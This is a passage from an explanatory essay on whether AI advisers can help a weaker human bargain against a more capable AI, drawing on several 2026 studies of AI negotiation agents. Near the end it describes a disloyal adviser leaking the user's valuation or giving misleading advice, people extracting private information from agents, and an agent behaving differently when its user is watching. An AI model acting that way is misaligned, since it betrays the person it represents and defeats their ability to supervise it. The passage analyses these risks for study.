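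A division procedure could reduce the risk by having H seal its report before S says anything. Slowing S to human speed would help less, because the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater at that pace.

### An adviser for the weaker side

An obvious remedy is to give H its own AI adviser. A good one could help H work out its midpoint, predict what S wants and find the cut that gives H the surplus.

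*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of help on 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's planned moves, and a delegate acted for the player. Each person played one game with each kind of help and could decide at every turn whether to use it.

The adviser was the most popular kind of help, the first choice of 44% of people, compared with 19% for the delegate. But it barely increased groups' gains. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible total gain, groups without AI averaged 0.537. Access to the adviser raised this by 0.006 and access to the delegate by 0.084, though the delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help at once.

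The advice seems to have been good, because accepted offers made with the adviser's help created about a fifth more joint surplus than accepted offers that players made alone. But players often changed or ignored the suggestions, perhaps partly because the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn. All three players in a group had access to the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether an adviser can help against a stronger opponent.

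Being represented by an AI may also put a person at a disadvantage. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide points in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split. The screen labelled some players as AI, although every player was human. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less, and the gap was about the same when the instructions said the AI was acting for a person. The other players could leave them out or offer them less. A rule that guarantees each party a share limits such discrimination, and S might not discriminate at all.

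The larger difficulty is that H must judge an adviser that also outthinks H. In *Project Deal*, the people represented by Haiku had weaker representation and apparently didn't notice. Helping to design an adviser may not help people judge it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that taking part in the design can lead people to trust the agent too much. After adding three details to their agent, one participant said it had "pretty much 99% captured everything".

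Even a very capable adviser may not be loyal. To help H, it has to learn H's valuation, which is what S needs. If the adviser leaks H's midpoint, S can take the whole surplus. Anthropic warns that people may find ways to make agents reveal information they should keep private. The adviser might also come from the same developer as S, or be a copy of the same model.

H could try to supervise the adviser, but *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that an agent behaves differently in a negotiation when its user is present. H may therefore be unable to predict how the adviser will act alone from its good behaviour under supervision.

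Bad advice can even make H give up its guaranteed share. Suppose H is the cutter, and a disloyal adviser claims that S badly wants the first fifth of the cake and will leave H the rest. If H cuts at 0.2, S takes the right-hand piece, which is worth 0.88 to S, and H gets the left-hand piece, which is worth 0.28 to H. H would be safer as the chooser, because it could look at both pieces and ignore the adviser.
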